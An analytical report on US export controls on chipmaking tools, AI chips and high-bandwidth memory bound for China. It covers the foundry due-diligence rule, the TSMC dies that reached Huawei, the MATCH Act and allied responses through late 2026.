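The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) added more tools to the bureau's lists and extended American controls to tools made abroad. The rule took effect on 2 December, though companies had until the end of the month to comply with most of the equipment controls. It was a response to a loophole that let foreign subsidiaries of American and allied toolmakers supply some Chinese factories on the Entity List without a licence, even when the parent company could not.

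BIS wrote two new versions of the foreign direct product rule. One covers foreign-made tools of the types barred from all of China. The other covers almost any tool going to one of the 16 Chinese factories that BIS marked with footnote 5 on the Entity List. Either can apply if the tool contains any controlled American content or a single chip made with American technology, so a toolmaker has practically no way to design around the rules.

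However, the exemption for allied countries covers Japan and the Netherlands, whose toolmakers matter most. An etching machine shipped to a footnote 5 factory from South Korea needs an American licence, but the same machine shipped from Japan needs only whatever licence Japan requires. The Biden administration granted the exemption while pressing both governments to match the American controls. They still had not fully done so when McGuire testified a year later.

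American toolmakers sold less to restricted factories in the three months after the rule, which McGuire takes as a sign of success. The drop shows that the rule bound American companies and their subsidiaries. It is weaker evidence of what ASML or Tokyo Electron would do if Washington withdrew the exemption against their governments' wishes.

### Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC in China

Companies from allied countries own some of the advanced factories in China. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, SK Hynix makes memory in Wuxi and Dalian, and TSMC makes 16- and 28-nanometre processors in Nanjing. The October 2022 controls would have cut these factories off from American tools, so BIS first gave the companies temporary permission and later made Samsung and SK Hynix "validated end users", approved buyers that do not need a licence for each shipment. TSMC received the same status for Nanjing.

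In August 2025 BIS announced that the Korean companies would lose this status at the end of the year, and TSMC lost its status on the same date. BIS said it intended to license what the Korean factories needed to keep running, but not what they would need to expand or modernise. All three companies received annual licences for 2026. They can supply their factories for now, but they need new approval each year, so Washington can tighten the terms without writing a new rule.

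### Servicing machines already in China

A lithography machine needs new parts, recalibration and software updates to stay accurate to a nanometre or two. In October 2022 the control on US persons ended on-site and remote support by American toolmakers at advanced Chinese factories. The allies have largely not restricted servicing, and McGuire says their companies still keep staff at SMIC and Huawei sites. He thinks China probably could not keep its DUV machines running without ASML.

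That is probably too strong, at least in the short run. SMIC's advanced factories lost their American engineers in 2022 and have expanded since, so they must have found other ways to maintain many complicated machines. But an ASML scanner is harder to maintain than most, and any loss of accuracy would soon show in a factory that depends on repeated exposures. A servicing ban would more likely cause a gradual fall in yield and output. McGuire says much the same elsewhere in the testimony, where he expects China's existing capacity to "degrade".

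His proposed remedy relies on General Prohibition 10 of the EAR, which forbids anyone to service or use an item they know was exported illegally. BIS would announce that any factory marked with footnote 5 had probably acquired some of its equipment illegally. Engineers of any nationality would then need a licence to work there. The approach needs no new legislation, but it treats all of a factory's equipment as suspect, including machines that ASML sold with a valid Dutch licence.

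### Components for Chinese toolmakers

China's own toolmakers buy many of the parts that are hardest to make from abroad. BIS has put most of these companies on the Entity List, which cuts them off from American parts, but the allies restrict only parts specially designed for tools they already control countrywide. Japan and the United States are the largest suppliers of these parts, and toolmakers often design their machines to accept parts from competing suppliers, so a Chinese company that loses an American part can often replace it with a Japanese one.

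Controls on components may matter more in the long run than controls on finished machines, because they slow the production of substitutes for those machines. They are also harder to enforce, because a power supply or a vacuum pump is small, has many uses and changes hands several times, whereas ASML knows where it installed each of its scanners.

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), the best-known Chinese lithography company, claims to source over 90 per cent of the key components in its chipmaking systems in China, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). If that figure is a count of parts, SMEE could still depend heavily on foreign suppliers, because a scanner is useless without its laser or its best lenses, however many of its other parts are Chinese.

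### Factories missing from the Entity List

SMIC, the memory maker YMTC and Huawei are on the Entity List, but many of their subsidiaries and partners are not. SMIC presents its new factories in Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin as 28-nanometre plants, though McGuire says there is evidence they are working on much finer chips. Some unlisted factories in Huawei's network are across the street from listed ones. CXMT, China's leading maker of working memory, was not on the list when McGuire testified. An unlisted factory can still buy older immersion machines, for its own use or to pass on.

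The allies' looser rules also matter for listed factories. McGuire cites an investigation by the House select committee on China, which found that ASML's and Tokyo Electron's revenue from Chinese buyers that are off limits to American companies more than tripled between 2022 and 2024, while their total revenue from China grew by 50 per cent. It also found that five factories now under comprehensive American controls were among the 30 biggest customers of every major toolmaker in those years, though some of those sales came before the factories were restricted, which makes this finding weaker evidence than it first appears.

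McGuire would bar all tools that process 300-millimetre wafers, the size used for every advanced chip, instead of trying to identify the factories. This would be much easier to enforce, but it would also cut off most factories working at 90 nanometres or below, including those that make chips for cars and household appliances. McGuire wants to cut off these factories too, because he expects China's share of such older chips to rise from 34 per cent in 2023 to 47 per cent in 2027. Allied governments have less reason to share this aim than that of slowing Chinese AI.

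### What China bought and what SMIC makes

The controls did not reduce China's spending on tools. These figures from SEMI, the industry's trade association, include Chinese-made tools and purchases by foreign-owned factories:

| Year | Spending in China ($ billion) | Share of world spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 18.7 | 26% |
| 2021 | 29.6 | 29% |
| 2022 | 28.3 | 26% |
| 2023 | 36.6 | 34% |
| 2024 | 49.6 | 42% |

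Imports make up most of China's spending on chipmaking tools. In 2024 the three big American toolmakers sold over $20 billion worth of tools to China, ASML over $11.5 billion and Tokyo Electron over $5.5 billion. Together these sales were about three quarters of the total. Chinese toolmakers had 14 per cent of their home market in 2023. Much of the spending was on tools for making older kinds of chip. Some buyers were stockpiling because they expected tighter rules, so the controls probably brought some purchases forward.

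SMIC's progress is a better test. By 2023 it was using immersion machines to make 7-nanometre phone chips for Huawei. In December 2025 the analysis firm TechInsights found that a Huawei phone chip had been made with a newer SMIC process, which it described as 5-nanometre class, though considerably less dense than TSMC's or Samsung's 5-nanometre chips. TSMC had started selling 5-nanometre chips in 2020, and Apple, AMD and Nvidia have long since moved on from 7-nanometre chips.

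Outside estimates of SMIC's yield are scarce. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that close to 40 per cent of Huawei's newest AI dies worked, up from about 20 per cent a year earlier. An Ascend die measures about 665 square millimetres, so roughly 80 fit on a wafer. At a 40 per cent yield, Huawei gets about 32 good dies per wafer, and the 1.6 million dies it reportedly planned for 2026 would take about 50,000 wafers, compared with about 100,000 at a 20 per cent yield.

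Either number is small compared with the capacity SMIC reportedly wanted. Gregory Allen of CSIS wrote in March 2025 that the company was aiming for about 50,000 7-nanometre wafers a month by the end of that year, enough in principle to make a year's supply of Ascend dies in a month or two. Phone chips take up part of that capacity, and a shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits how many dies Huawei can use. Even so, the mismatch is so large that SMIC has probably fallen well short of its target, though outsiders can't tell whether it is making fewer wafers than planned or getting fewer working dies from each one.

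McGuire credits the controls with widening China's lag in processor manufacturing from two generations in 2019 to three. The case is convincing for the EUV controls, because SMIC got stuck close to where the formula predicts a factory with only immersion machines would struggle. It is less convincing for the later rules, because SMIC kept adding 7-nanometre capacity under them. The controls have limited the quality of Chinese chips more than the number China can make.

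### Chinese lithography in late 2026

China's toolmakers have advanced fastest in etching and deposition. McGuire estimated in late 2025 that a factory using only Chinese equipment could probably manage lithography no better than 90 nanometres. That estimate may already be out of date. In July 2026 a Shanghai company delivered its first five immersion DUV machines, and a factory began testing them for 28-nanometre production, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026).

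China's target is still only about five such machines a year, compared with about 130 from ASML (James 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*). At that rate, China would need 18 years to build as many as it bought from ASML in 2024. The tests will also have to show that the machines are accurate enough, and run long enough without stopping, for a commercial factory. Making 7-nanometre chips with them would require better overlay than making 28-nanometre chips, because of the repeated exposures.

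Chinese EUV machines are further off. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype that generated EUV light but had not made working chips. By August 2026 it still had not. In October a Shanghai start-up showed a 15-watt EUV light source. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) estimates that the source is three to five years from mass production. ASML's production machines had reached about 250 watts by 2018, and a dimmer source takes longer to expose each wafer. *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'*, in Tom's Hardware, quotes an analyst who makes that comparison. ASML's customers did not begin high-volume production with EUV until about 15 years later, around 2019. China should need less time than that, because it knows the method works and can hire people who have built such machines, but how much less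 is unknown.

### The industry's reply and the MATCH Act

ASML opposes wider controls, arguing that they would defeat their own purpose by speeding up Chinese toolmaking, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. American toolmakers have long argued that Chinese sales pay for research, and that controls merely hand customers to foreign rivals unless allies join in. That last point supports the alignment that McGuire wants, but not a countrywide ban that would cost American companies much of their $20 billion in Chinese sales.

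ASML's argument that a ban would speed up Chinese development has some merit. A Chinese factory that can buy a proven ASML scanner has little reason to help a local company debug an inferior one, and a ban would give it one. But Beijing has been paying for lithography research for two decades and will continue even if ASML is allowed to sell. With Chinese output at five machines a year, a ban on immersion machines would hurt China's chipmakers far more in the next few years than faster domestic development could help them. The argument is stronger for etching and deposition tools, where Chinese substitutes are closer to matching foreign ones.

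Congress took up the question in April 2026 with the MATCH Act, whose main targets are ASML and Japan's Nikon and Canon, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*. The original bill would have banned DUV exports to all of China, restricted five Chinese companies by name and given allies 150 days to follow, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced an amended bill on 22 April. The US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) gives allies 240 days, with one possible extension of 60. If they haven't adopted equivalent controls by then, the bill requires the Commerce Department to extend American controls to their companies' tools.

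The committee's text addresses all the gaps McGuire described. It requires a licence for servicing, which it defines to include remote software updates and training. It treats every Chinese toolmaker as a restricted factory, which would cut off their supply of components from allied countries. For unlisted factories, it relies on countrywide controls that cover at least the tools already barred and many more immersion machines. Existing foreign-owned factories in China, such as Samsung's, would be exempt as long as they stay foreign-owned, but new ones would not.

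The waiting period could allow China to stockpile machines, a risk the text acknowledges. At the 2024 rate, China would receive about 59 more immersion machines in 240 days, or 74 in 300. Its own industry would take 12 to 15 years to make that many at its current target.

In July supporters moved to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and a measure on chip tracking. The Dutch government called the bill's reach over ASML's sales unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's revenue, and up to $9 billion of sales are at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, told parliament on 26 November that Washington should not decide export policy for Dutch companies.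 His government is working with France, Germany and the European Commission, and will ask for an exemption if the bill passes (EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits* (2026)).

Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the package of chip measures on 3 December. Five days later a senior House Republican published a defence bill that included a softened MATCH Act. McGuire said the softened version would still require a ban on American technology in several important tools that companies may now sell to China (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). The House could vote within days, but the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego considered the measure too broad and said it might have to wait until 2027 (IO+, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*, 2026). Sjoerdsma arranged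 talks in Washington for 9 and 10 December to try to stop the measure.

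## TSMC's dies for Huawei and the foundry rule

Huawei gets processor dies from SMIC, but it also obtained a large stock made by TSMC, which American law has barred from supplying it since September 2020. TSMC made the dies for another Chinese company and says it has not supplied Huawei since that date. BIS responded in January 2025 with the foundry due-diligence rule, under which a foundry or packaging company must treat nearly every advanced processor as a controlled AI chip until a trusted company vouches for it. In November 2026 BIS narrowed the ways a company can do this, and TSMC and Samsung stopped some shipments within days.

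### The dies in Huawei's Ascend chips

In October 2024 TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a processor die made by TSMC. The design matched one that TSMC was producing for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to Bitmain, which makes bitcoin-mining machines. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and told the US government. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. In November BIS ordered TSMC by letter to stop shipping AI chips of 7 nanometres or finer to Chinese customers, and in January 2025 it added Sophgo to the Entity List.

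Gregory Allen of CSIS wrote in March 2025 that Huawei had more than 2 million TSMC dies, and a month later Lennart Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, put the figure at nearly 3 million. The US lawmaker John Moolenaar wrote of "millions" in a letter to BIS quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*, and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote "potentially millions".

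The 910B uses one such die, and the 910C uses two. If Huawei put all the dies into 910Cs and lost a quarter of the chips in packaging, as Allen estimated, it would have 750,000 to 1.1 million 910Cs. Measured by TPP, those would equal roughly 600,000 to 900,000 H200s. One customer's orders at TSMC may therefore have brought China nearly as much computing power as all 880,000 chips that BIS has licensed for sale there, though Huawei also needed high-bandwidth memory to use the dies.

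There is no public breakdown of how many Ascend dies came from TSMC and how many from SMIC. TSMC's dies would have lasted Huawei about four years or more at the 200,000 chips a year that Kessler estimated, and about one year at 800,000. TechInsights was still finding TSMC dies in 910Cs in October 2025, a year after TSMC cut off Sophgo. TSMC probably supplied more of the dies in the Ascend chips sold up to then than SMIC did.

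Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, though no penalty has become public since. The law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the sales, so a $1 billion fine would imply sales of at least $500 million. At about $10,000 for a 7-nanometre wafer, $500 million would buy 50,000 wafers, which have room for 4 million Ascend dies. At a yield of 50 to 75 per cent, 2 to 3 million of those dies would work. The reported penalty is therefore consistent with the estimates of the number of dies.

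### Why TSMC's checks failed

TSMC depended on its customer to say who would use the chip and how fast it was. Any die made for Huawei needed a licence, whatever its performance, while a die for an unlisted Chinese company needed one only if it met the thresholds in 3A090. The Ascend die, which is half of a 910C, has a TPP of about 6,200, so it exceeds the 4,800 threshold by itself. After the 2023 revision, an accurate specification would have stopped the order even if nobody had suspected Huawei.

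To help foundries, BIS had introduced a "red flag" in 2023, a warning sign that obliges a seller to investigate before shipping, for products with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. The Ascend die could well have fallen below the transistor threshold. Nvidia's A100, which TSMC made with similar 7-nanometre technology, has 54 billion transistors on 826 square millimetres. At the same density, the 665-square-millimetre Ascend die would hold about 44 billion.

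The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged this weakness in January 2025, when it concluded that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could exceed the limits in 3A090. It also found that foundries often had no good way to check what a customer told them. A contract may forbid the foundry from analysing the design file, and an engineer who can read the file may still struggle to work out the chip's performance.

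Packaging makes the problem worse because a customer can order a die just small enough to avoid suspicion, then pay an OSAT, a company that packages and tests chips for others, to combine it with more dies. The foundry may have checked the die correctly and still have contributed to a controlled chip. BIS therefore looked for quantities that manufacturers could verify. A foundry knows which process it used, and it can work with the packager to establish how many transistors the package contains.

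### The January 2025 presumption

The foundry rule presumes that a logic chip (one that processes data rather than storing it) belongs in 3A090.a and is meant for data centres if a foundry made it at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors. Without the presumption about data centres, many weaker chips would qualify for the exemption for products not designed or marketed for data centres.

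The presumption applies only to foundries and OSATs, so a shop that sells a finished phone does not have to overcome it. It also covers transfers within a country, such as a delivery from TSMC to a packaging plant elsewhere in Taiwan. Unless the foundry or OSAT can overcome the presumption, the chip needs whatever licence an actual data-centre accelerator would need.

One way to overcome it depends on who designed the chip. BIS published a list of 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and the Taiwanese company MediaTek. Other companies can apply, and a committee of several government agencies reviews their ownership, export record and ability to prevent diversion. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, another D:5 country or Macau cannot join the list. BIS reasoned that these companies might come under heavy pressure to give foundries false information.

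A designer that is not on the list may still count as "authorised" if it is headquartered in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries and has no parent in D:5 or Macau. It must give the foundry information about itself and its chips, which the foundry reports to BIS every quarter. The foundry also fills in a questionnaire about the customer that covers warning signs, such as a freight company named as the final destination or a buyer who is paying too much. BIS expected this arrangement to let foundries do most of their business without a licence.

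From April 2026, a designer was supposed to have authorised status for only 180 days after applying for full approval. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) later postponed this change to 31 December.

If the designer has neither status, the manufacturers can overcome the presumption by confirming that the finished package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors. The foundry can confirm this if it packages the chip itself outside D:5 and Macau. Otherwise the confirmation, called an attestation, must come from an OSAT on a separate approved list. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion for shipments in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

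Nobody has to count actual transistors. The rule uses an approximation for each die and adds up the results for the package:

approximate transistor count = transistors the process can fit in 1 mm² × die area in mm²

TSMC's 7-nanometre process can fit about 91 million transistors in a square millimetre, so the Ascend die would count as having 61 billion, twice the limit, though it probably contains far fewer. If the rule had been in force when Sophgo placed its orders, TSMC would have needed a licence because of the die's size and process alone, even if it had not discovered any connection with Huawei.

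### What packagers have to confirm

The rule gives packaging companies a formal role in enforcement. The approved list has 24 companies, including ASE, the American company Amkor, Samsung, Intel and TSMC itself. BIS chose them from companies already packaging or testing advanced logic chips, and vetted each one. None is headquartered in China, so the large Chinese packager JCET cannot give an attestation that a foundry may rely on.

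A packager can see things the foundry can't, including how many dies go into the package and whether there is memory beside them. But the foundry needs the attestation before it ships the dies, when the package doesn't yet exist. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents American chipmakers and many foreign ones, told BIS that an OSAT could not accurately certify a product it had not yet received. It wanted BIS to let foundries ship to an approved OSAT without an attestation.

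The association is right that the early attestation is a promise about a plan, but it is still useful because it puts the plan on record before the dies leave the foundry. An approved OSAT is also subject to the presumption when it ships the finished chip, so BIS could drop the early attestation and still have a check at that point. However, BIS would lose the chance to stop a doubtful order before the dies were made and shipped.

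The association also pointed out that only a company doing the packaging can verify the transistor count, but BIS had opened the list to companies that only test chips. Several listed companies, such as Taiwan's Ardentec and South Korea's Doosan Tesna, mainly do testing. The rule also did not specify whether approval of a parent company extends to its plants abroad, such as Amkor's packaging plant in Shanghai. The association asked BIS to accept the parent's attestation even for packaging done in a D:5 country, which would be easier for companies but would rely on the parent to supervise work in China.

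It also wanted BIS to leave "dummy" transistors out of the count. Designers add these to keep the surface of a die even during manufacturing, and they do no computing. They don't affect the count under the formula, which depends on the area of the die, however the designer has used it. Excluding them would mean examining the design, the kind of check BIS was trying to avoid.

### Eighteen months of doubtful enforcement

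The foundry rule's presumption that a chip belongs in 3A090.a has little effect if such chips need no licence for the destination. The rule relied on the worldwide licence requirement of January 2025. In May 2025, the Trump administration said it would not enforce that requirement. The administration did not withdraw the foundry rule, but it left foundries unsure whether they still had to follow the rule.

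If TSMC sends a die to a designer in Malaysia, a worldwide licence requirement means it must either overcome the presumption that the die is a controlled AI chip or apply for a licence. Without that requirement, TSMC can accept the presumption and ship the die without a licence, because Malaysia was not then among the countries for which such chips needed one. Shipments to Chinese companies needed a licence wherever the companies were, but a front company in Malaysia would hide that it was Chinese.

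In July 2026, Warren complained to BIS that Kessler had failed to confirm that the bureau was enforcing the worldwide requirement, according to the Senate Banking Committee (2026). In August, Moolenaar asked for a briefing on how BIS would clarify the rule and whether it had found any chips diverted because foundries had ignored it. Nobody has published evidence of another case as large as Sophgo's from this period, but this is weak evidence that none occurred, because the reporting duties were also in doubt.

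### The November 2026 amendment

The foundry part of the 19 November rule removes the attestations for some designers. According to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a report in a South Korean electronics newspaper, this applies to any designer that is located in a country for which AI accelerators now need a licence, including Malaysia, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one. These designers can now overcome the presumption only through approved or authorised status.

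Suppose a Malaysian-owned company in Penang designs a chip for network equipment. The company is not on the approved list, and Malaysia is not among the countries whose designers can be authorised. TSMC makes the chip at 7 nanometres with a die of 275 square millimetres, which comes to 25 billion transistors under the formula. ASE packages it in Taiwan for delivery to Malaysia.

Until 18 November, ASE could attest that the package had fewer than 30 billion transistors. TSMC and ASE could then classify the chip by its actual performance and, if it was below the thresholds in 3A090, deliver it without a licence. They could have done this even if the package contained high-bandwidth memory. Since BIS was not enforcing the worldwide requirement, it was doubtful whether they needed the attestation.

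From 19 November, ASE's attestation no longer overcomes the legal presumption that the chip is a data-centre accelerator, even though the chip has not changed. Such chips now need a licence for Malaysia. The designer can apply to join the approved list, or the manufacturers can apply for a licence. The table shows how the presumption can be overcome when the same chip comes from other designers.

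| Designer | Until 18 November 2026 | From 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved company, such as Nvidia | through its status | through its status |
| Unlisted Japanese company | authorised status or an attestation | authorised status or an attestation |
| Unlisted Malaysian company | an attestation | only by joining the approved list |
| Unlisted Chinese company | an attestation | no way, so a licence is needed |

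One account describes the foundry rule's aim as stopping Chinese investors from setting up companies in Southeast Asia and splitting their AI chips into pieces that each fall below the transistor limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the aim more generally, as gaining oversight of companies that use advanced factories in third countries.

A designer using technology from several years ago could build a controlled accelerator of about 30 billion transistors, though BIS had called it "very unlikely" that a package below the 30-billion limit would be an advanced AI chip. Slightly less than half an Ascend die would count as 30 billion transistors and have a TPP of about 3,100 and a performance density of 9.4, well within paragraph a.2 of 3A090. An attestation removed the presumption without making such a chip legal, and the foundry then relied once more on the customer's account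 of how fast the chip was.

### Halted orders at TSMC and Samsung

TSMC told its staff to halt affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtains an American licence, according to two people quoted in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Chinese designers can generally still order 28- and 40-nanometre chips that use neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging. TSMC said only that it would comply with the new regulations as applicable.

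The presumption does not cover those older processes, which use planar transistors, so TSMC's conditions on memory and packaging are stricter than required. They make sense as a precaution, because a customer could in principle reach the TPP threshold by joining many slow dies in one package.

Another source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process until 19 November. Reuters could not verify the arrangements. If the source is right, the 2024 letter and the foundry rule had not shut Chinese AI companies out of TSMC's advanced factories, and those companies have now lost a supplier that only SMIC could replace inside China.

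Samsung also paused deliveries. *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026) says the Financial Times named ByteDance and Kunlun, Baidu's AI chip business, as Samsung customers in China. Samsung is still supplying them with some chips, and the number it is holding back is unconfirmed. *TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China* (Faisal, 2026) says Nikkei Asia reported that TSMC had also put shipments to some non-Chinese developers on hold while it checked them.

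### Phone chips and car chips

Nearly all new phone processors, and many chips for cars and televisions, are made with processes at 16 nanometres or below. TSMC began mass production at 16 nanometres in 2015, and its process fits about 29 million transistors in a square millimetre. At that density, the largest die a lithography machine can normally print in one exposure, 858 square millimetres, would count as having 25 billion transistors. An ordinary single-die chip made with that process therefore cannot reach the 30-billion limit, but one from a Chinese designer now needs a licence.

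Phone processors use newer technology but are small. Xiaomi's XRING O1, which TSMC makes at 3 nanometres, has 19 billion transistors on about 109 square millimetres. Before the amendment, an attestation could plausibly have cleared such a chip. An industry source told the Financial Times that Washington would probably license consumer phone chips, but that waiting for licences could seriously disrupt production. BIS would also have to judge them by a different standard from the H200, whose case-by-case review depends on sales to American users.

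The Semiconductor Industry Association had suggested a simpler solution in March 2025: exempting chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors. If BIS was worried that customers would combine such chips, the exemption could exclude any with high-bandwidth memory or connections for joining dies. At 16 nanometres, the exemption would cover dies of up to about 345 square millimetres, which includes most car and television chips. It would not cover the XRING O1 or other leading phone processors.

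The association also wanted to exempt test chips that a foundry makes to check its own processes, and wafers that several customers share to split the cost of prototypes. It proposed limiting each customer to 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per shared run. Six hundred dies the size of Huawei's would make at most 300 of its 910C chips. That is negligible beside the roughly one million that the Sophgo orders could have supplied, unless customers could repeat such runs without limit.

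These exemptions would remove much of the paperwork at little risk, and they wouldn't weaken the case for the rule, which is that a mistaken approval does more harm than a delayed shipment. Huawei needed to deceive TSMC only once to keep receiving dies for a long time, and BIS could not recover them afterwards. BIS can also supervise foundries far more easily than it can trace accelerators through thousands of resellers, because only a handful of companies can make advanced logic chips for others. Warren makes a similar point in defence of the presumption, which requires the foundry to establish that an order is safe before it ships.

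The burden falls partly on companies that have done nothing suspicious. According to 이, mainly small and medium-sized designers without approved status had used the attestations, and South Korean packagers stand to lose some of these designers' business. The approved list gives established companies an advantage over new ones, which have no export record for the committee to examine. How serious these effects are will depend on how quickly BIS approves new designers in places like Malaysia.

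The rule also still depends on identifying a customer's owners. A front company in Germany or Japan, where accelerators need no licence, could order large dies if it hid its Chinese owners well enough. In new guidance, TSMC tells staff to examine parent companies, major shareholders, packagers and shipping routes, including for orders placed through companies in Taiwan, the United States, Europe and Japan.

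## High-bandwidth memory

Every Ascend chip also needs memory, and until the end of 2024 Huawei could buy HBM abroad, mostly from Samsung. The 2022 and 2023 controls covered AI processors but not memory stacks sold separately. BIS extended the controls to these stacks in December 2024. Since then, Chinese designers have relied on stockpiled HBM, stacks that reach China through intermediaries, and the first HBM made in Chinese factories.

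### How a stack is made

HBM starts as DRAM, the working memory in every computer. The manufacturer etches thousands of deep, narrow holes into a wafer of memory dies and fills them with copper. It then glues the wafer to a carrier and grinds down the back until only about 50 micrometres of silicon remain and the copper can make contact on both sides. After cutting the wafer into dies, it stacks eight or twelve of them on a base die that manages communication with the processor. Tiny solder bumps connect each die to the one below. SK Hynix melts all the bumps in a stack at once and fills the gaps with liquid resin, while Samsung and Micron press the dies together with a film between them.

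The copper columns carry data straight down through the stack, so it can have far more data lines than a memory chip that connects at its edges:

bandwidth = number of lines × bits per second on each line ÷ 8

An HBM3E stack has 1,024 data lines, while a phone's memory chip typically has 64. Micron gives the stack's bandwidth as more than 1,200 gigabytes per second. HBM4, the newest generation, has 2,048 lines. Each runs at 11 billion bits per second or more, for a total of about 2,800 gigabytes per second or more.

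Few companies make HBM, partly because one bad die or joint can ruin a stack. If a company gets each of eight layers right 96 per cent of the time, 72 per cent of its stacks will be good, but at 84 per cent per layer only 25 per cent will be. The DRAM industry had also shrunk to three large manufacturers before AI created much demand for stacks, and nobody else had both modern DRAM and the money to learn stacking. Customers also spend months testing a new supplier's stacks, because a faulty one wastes the expensive processor next to it. SK Hynix took 50 per cent of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 per cent and Micron 18 per cent, according to Counterpoint Research figures in Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026).

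### The density limit

Entry 3A090.c sets its limit on bandwidth density at 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. BIS (2024) chose density rather than total bandwidth so that designers could not avoid the control by using more, smaller stacks. It noted that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the limit.

For example, a stack of HBM2E, the generation that Samsung sold to Huawei, has 1,024 lines that each carry 3.2 billion bits per second, so it moves about 410 gigabytes per second. It covers roughly 110 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 3.7 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. To get down to 2, the stack would have to cover 205 square millimetres, and an HBM3E stack would have to cover 600. The areas in the table are approximate.

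| Memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Area (mm²) | Density | Sale to a Chinese company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 256 | 92 | 2.8 | licence, with an exception for some uses |
| HBM2E | 410 | 110 | 3.7 | licence, presumption of denial |
| HBM3 | 819 | 120 | 6.8 | licence, presumption of denial |
| HBM3E | 1,200 | 120 | 10 | licence, presumption of denial |
| GDDR7 (graphics memory) | 128 | 168 | 0.8 | outside 3A090.c |
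| LPDDR5X (phone memory) | 68 | 174 | 0.4 | outside 3A090.c |

The exception applies below a density of 3.3, which CSIS mistakenly gives as the threshold for the control. Under BIS's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)*, an American or allied company can sell the memory for use in China only to the company designing the finished chip, not to a distributor, and must ship it directly to the packaging plant. If the plant's owner is not an American or allied company, the finished chips go back to the exporter, which counts the memory stacks in them. If the discrepancy exceeds 1 per cent, further shipments stop until someone explains it. The finished chip must also stay below the thresholds for AI accelerators, so the exception does not cover memory for Huawei's Ascend line.

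Samsung and SK Hynix make their stacks in South Korea with American tools, which brings the stacks under the foreign direct product rule. The companies need a licence to sell HBM to anyone in China or Macau, or to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere else. If the recipient in China is a foreign company, BIS reviews the application with a presumption of approval. A sale to a Taiwanese distributor needs no licence unless the seller knows the stacks are going on to a Chinese company.

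### Memory inside a finished chip

3A090.c does not cover memory already packaged with a processor, because BIS reasoned that the limits on processors would cover such products. That is true of an H100, whose processor is itself controlled, but a package that combines several stacks of HBM with a processor too weak to need a licence falls under neither control.

SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* alleged in April 2025 that intermediaries were using this opening. In its account, the distributor CoAsia supplied Samsung stacks to Faraday, a Taiwanese chip-design company, which had them packaged beside a cheap processor. The package could go to China without a licence, and the buyer could then detach the stacks and use them in AI chips.

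Such a package might be illegal even under the existing rule, which tests whether processing is the package's "dominant function". It hardly is if the processor was included only to get the memory through customs. But BIS would have to establish what the package was for, and a weak processor with fast memory can have legitimate uses, for example in network equipment.

There is no direct count of the stacks that have travelled this way. Epoch AI treated the unusual rise in the two companies' monthly revenue as sales of restricted HBM, converted it at $15 per gigabyte and assumed that Huawei received 80 per cent. The result was enough memory for about 150,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2025 and 80,000 of a newer model, the 950DT, in 2026. Epoch calls the estimate highly speculative. It could easily be too high for 2026, when rising memory prices would have lifted a distributor's revenue even if it sold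 no more chips. Sources also told Reuters that HBM bought through unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price, in which case the same revenue represents less memory. The estimate could also be too low, because it leaves out any smuggler other than these two companies.

### The stockpile

Chinese companies stockpiled HBM in preparation for a ban. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance*, published in December 2024, reported that Huawei, Alibaba and others had been doing so since early that year. It predicted "a furious rush" in the month BIS gave companies to comply.

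SemiAnalysis put the final stock at 13 million stacks, of which 11.4 million came from Samsung. Samsung shipped 7 million of these in the last month, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. A 910C uses eight stacks, and Epoch AI assumes that a fifth of the chips fail in packaging. The 7 million stacks shipped in the grace period would therefore have supplied memory for 700,000 910Cs, more than Epoch thinks Huawei had made by the end of 2025.

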